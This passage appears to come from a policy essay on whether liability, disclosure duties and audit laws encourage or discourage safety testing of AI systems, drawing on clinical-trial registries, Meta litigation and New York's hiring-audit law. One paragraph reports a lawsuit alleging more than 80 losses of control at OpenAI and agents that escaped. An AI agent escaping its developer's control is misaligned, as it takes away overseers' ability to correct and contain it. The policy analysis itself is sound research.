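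In medicine, public registries record clinical trials, so outsiders can see that a company has run a trial even if it never publishes the result. A similar register for AI could record each outside test when the tester first gets access. But if buyers in the example could see that a company had tested, they would assume that an unpublished result was bad, and the test would be worth only 100 again. A register would therefore make bad results harder to hide, but it wouldn't give companies a reason to run more tests.

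### Internal research as evidence in court

Companies in several industries have had their own knowledge used against them. Polinsky and Shavell cite litigation over Merck's painkiller Vioxx, medical devices made by Guidant, Ford's cars, and tobacco. Dahm and colleagues add a trial that revealed a Johnson & Johnson division had failed to warn of the risks of its artificial hips. After Vioxx and similar scandals, US law began to require companies to publish basic results of clinical trials or face fines of up to $10,000 a day.

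These cases show that hiding a known danger can be expensive, but they can't show how many companies decided not to look for dangers, because a company that never ran a study has no damaging report for a court to find.

In March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for failing to protect children from sexual predators and misleading the public about safety, according to Harvard Gazette (2026). The same month, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had designed their platforms with addictive features that harmed a young woman. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* (2026) reports that the award was $6 million, half of it punitive, and predicts that lawyers will use the same strategy in a suit against OpenAI by Nippon Life, an insurance company.

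Vanian (2026), in *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety*, writes that Meta hired social scientists more than a decade ago partly to show that it took risks seriously, and that such research can later count against a company in court. Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified in both cases, said the research findings seemed to contradict what the company told the public. The National CIO Review's *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* reports concern that some companies may now cut back on sensitive research or restrict access to their data. The concern is plausible, but neither article measures a decline in research. Meta might have avoided the apparent contradiction by publishing the findings or making more modest claims about safety.

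OpenAI's dispute with California is the closest example in AI safety. The California Attorney General's lawsuit cites the company's admission of more than 80 losses of control in its introduction. A developer with poorer monitoring might have counted fewer incidents and had less to admit. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered subpoenas largely with public information and redacted documents. OpenAI replied that it was working on the problem and that "every major AI lab" faced it, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). If other labs do face the same problem, a lawsuit based on one company's own count could lead them to keep worse records.

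But the state also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. A developer that only missed them could still be liable if the court decided it should have noticed. The law treats a company as knowing what it should have found out, which is called "constructive knowledge". Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield* uses the term for what the evidence in the Meta and Google trials revealed.

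Whether liability encourages testing could depend on how courts treat developers that didn't test. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of a fault that would cost $30 million to fix. If the fault is there, the developer expects to pay $10 million in damages if it never tested, but $60 million if it found the fault and ignored it. A developer that found the fault would therefore fix it. Not counting the price of the test, the developer would pay an average of $6 million if it tested and $2 million if it didn't, so testing would cost it $4 million more. If courts instead punished a failure to test as severely as ignoring a known fault, the average without testing would rise to $12 million, and testing would save the developer $6 million.

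### New York's hiring audits

The best evidence from AI so far comes from a New York City law on hiring software. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to choose job applicants have had to get an independent audit every year and publish the results. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different races and sexes. Employers can still use a tool that does badly in the audit, but other discrimination laws apply.

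For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for these audits and found that only 18 had published one. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had published one, or about 5%. American regulators often see a warning sign of discrimination when a group's selection rate is below 80% of the most successful group's. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 80%, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, possibly most, would be. Several auditors also had clients who had paid for a required audit and then declined to publish it.

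The researchers suggest that lawyers may consider publishing a bad result riskier than breaking the audit law. The law's maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, or about $547,500 a year for one violation, while a discrimination case could cost much more. No federal body had promised to protect employers from lawsuits over the audit results they published.

This is good evidence that some companies hide results when they can, but weaker evidence that they avoid testing. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so many of those without a published audit may not have needed one. Of the 26 that answered the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One had stopped using the tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere.

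Enforcement was also weak because the city relied on complaints and, as far as the researchers knew, had received none. *Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing system. Legal advice may change if enforcement improves. After a critical review of the city's enforcement, DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) encouraged employers to avoid significant penalties by getting an audit that met the law's requirements.

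An employer with a biased hiring tool mostly risks claims from applicants, who are easy to identify, while people harmed by the misuse of a frontier AI model may never trace the harm to its developer. The developer may therefore have less to fear from a published result, but also less reason to look for the fault.

### Legal protection for good-faith testers

Outside researchers who test a released model without the developer's invitation could be sued for breaking its terms of use or getting around its safeguards. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop at which many speakers wanted a "safe harbor", a rule that protects people who test in good faith. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that existing protections covered security research but needed to extend explicitly to other problems, such as discrimination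 and harmful outputs. Deborah Raji, a researcher who has worked as an auditor, said that auditors also lacked protection against retaliation.

A rule protecting independent researchers would make it harder for companies to remain ignorant of faults in their systems. A developer gains little by avoiding a test if an independent researcher can run it anyway and publish the result. But these researchers usually can't access a model before its release, so the protection would mainly help uncover faults that outsiders can find in public products.

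Protecting the company's own results is more controversial. If courts could not use a good-faith test as evidence against the company that paid for it, companies would have less to lose by testing. But victims would lose some of their best evidence, and a company could test, find a serious fault and do nothing. Lawmakers could limit the protection to companies that fixed the fault promptly and reported it to a regulator. Connecticut's pilot has a similar condition for developers that ignore a required correction. But companies most want protection for the faults they can't easily fix.

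### Counting the tests that nobody publishes

Published results can't show whether disclosure duties discourage testing. Suppose a developer runs 40 tests a year and publishes the ten most flattering. A law then requires it to publish every result, and it runs only 20 tests. The number of published results doubles even though the developer has halved its testing.

To detect whether a new duty reduces testing, someone would have to count the tests that developers planned, started and cancelled, including any their lawyers commissioned. Embedded assessors such as METR could do this confidentially at several companies and publish only the totals. The count should separate tests for faults that developers can fix cheaply from tests for faults they can't, since the theory predicts the largest fall in the second group. It should also include developers not subject to the duty, because the amount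 of testing might have changed without it.

Researchers could use the same method to study the effect of lawsuits. If Meta and similar companies cut back their research on children's safety after March 2026 but continued research on subjects that had not come up in court, fear of liability would be a likely cause. For AI developers, the most useful ruling to study would be on whether failing to test is itself negligent. If a court ruled that it is, and testing then increased mainly at developers within that court's jurisdiction, this would be strong evidence that liability can make companies look for faults.
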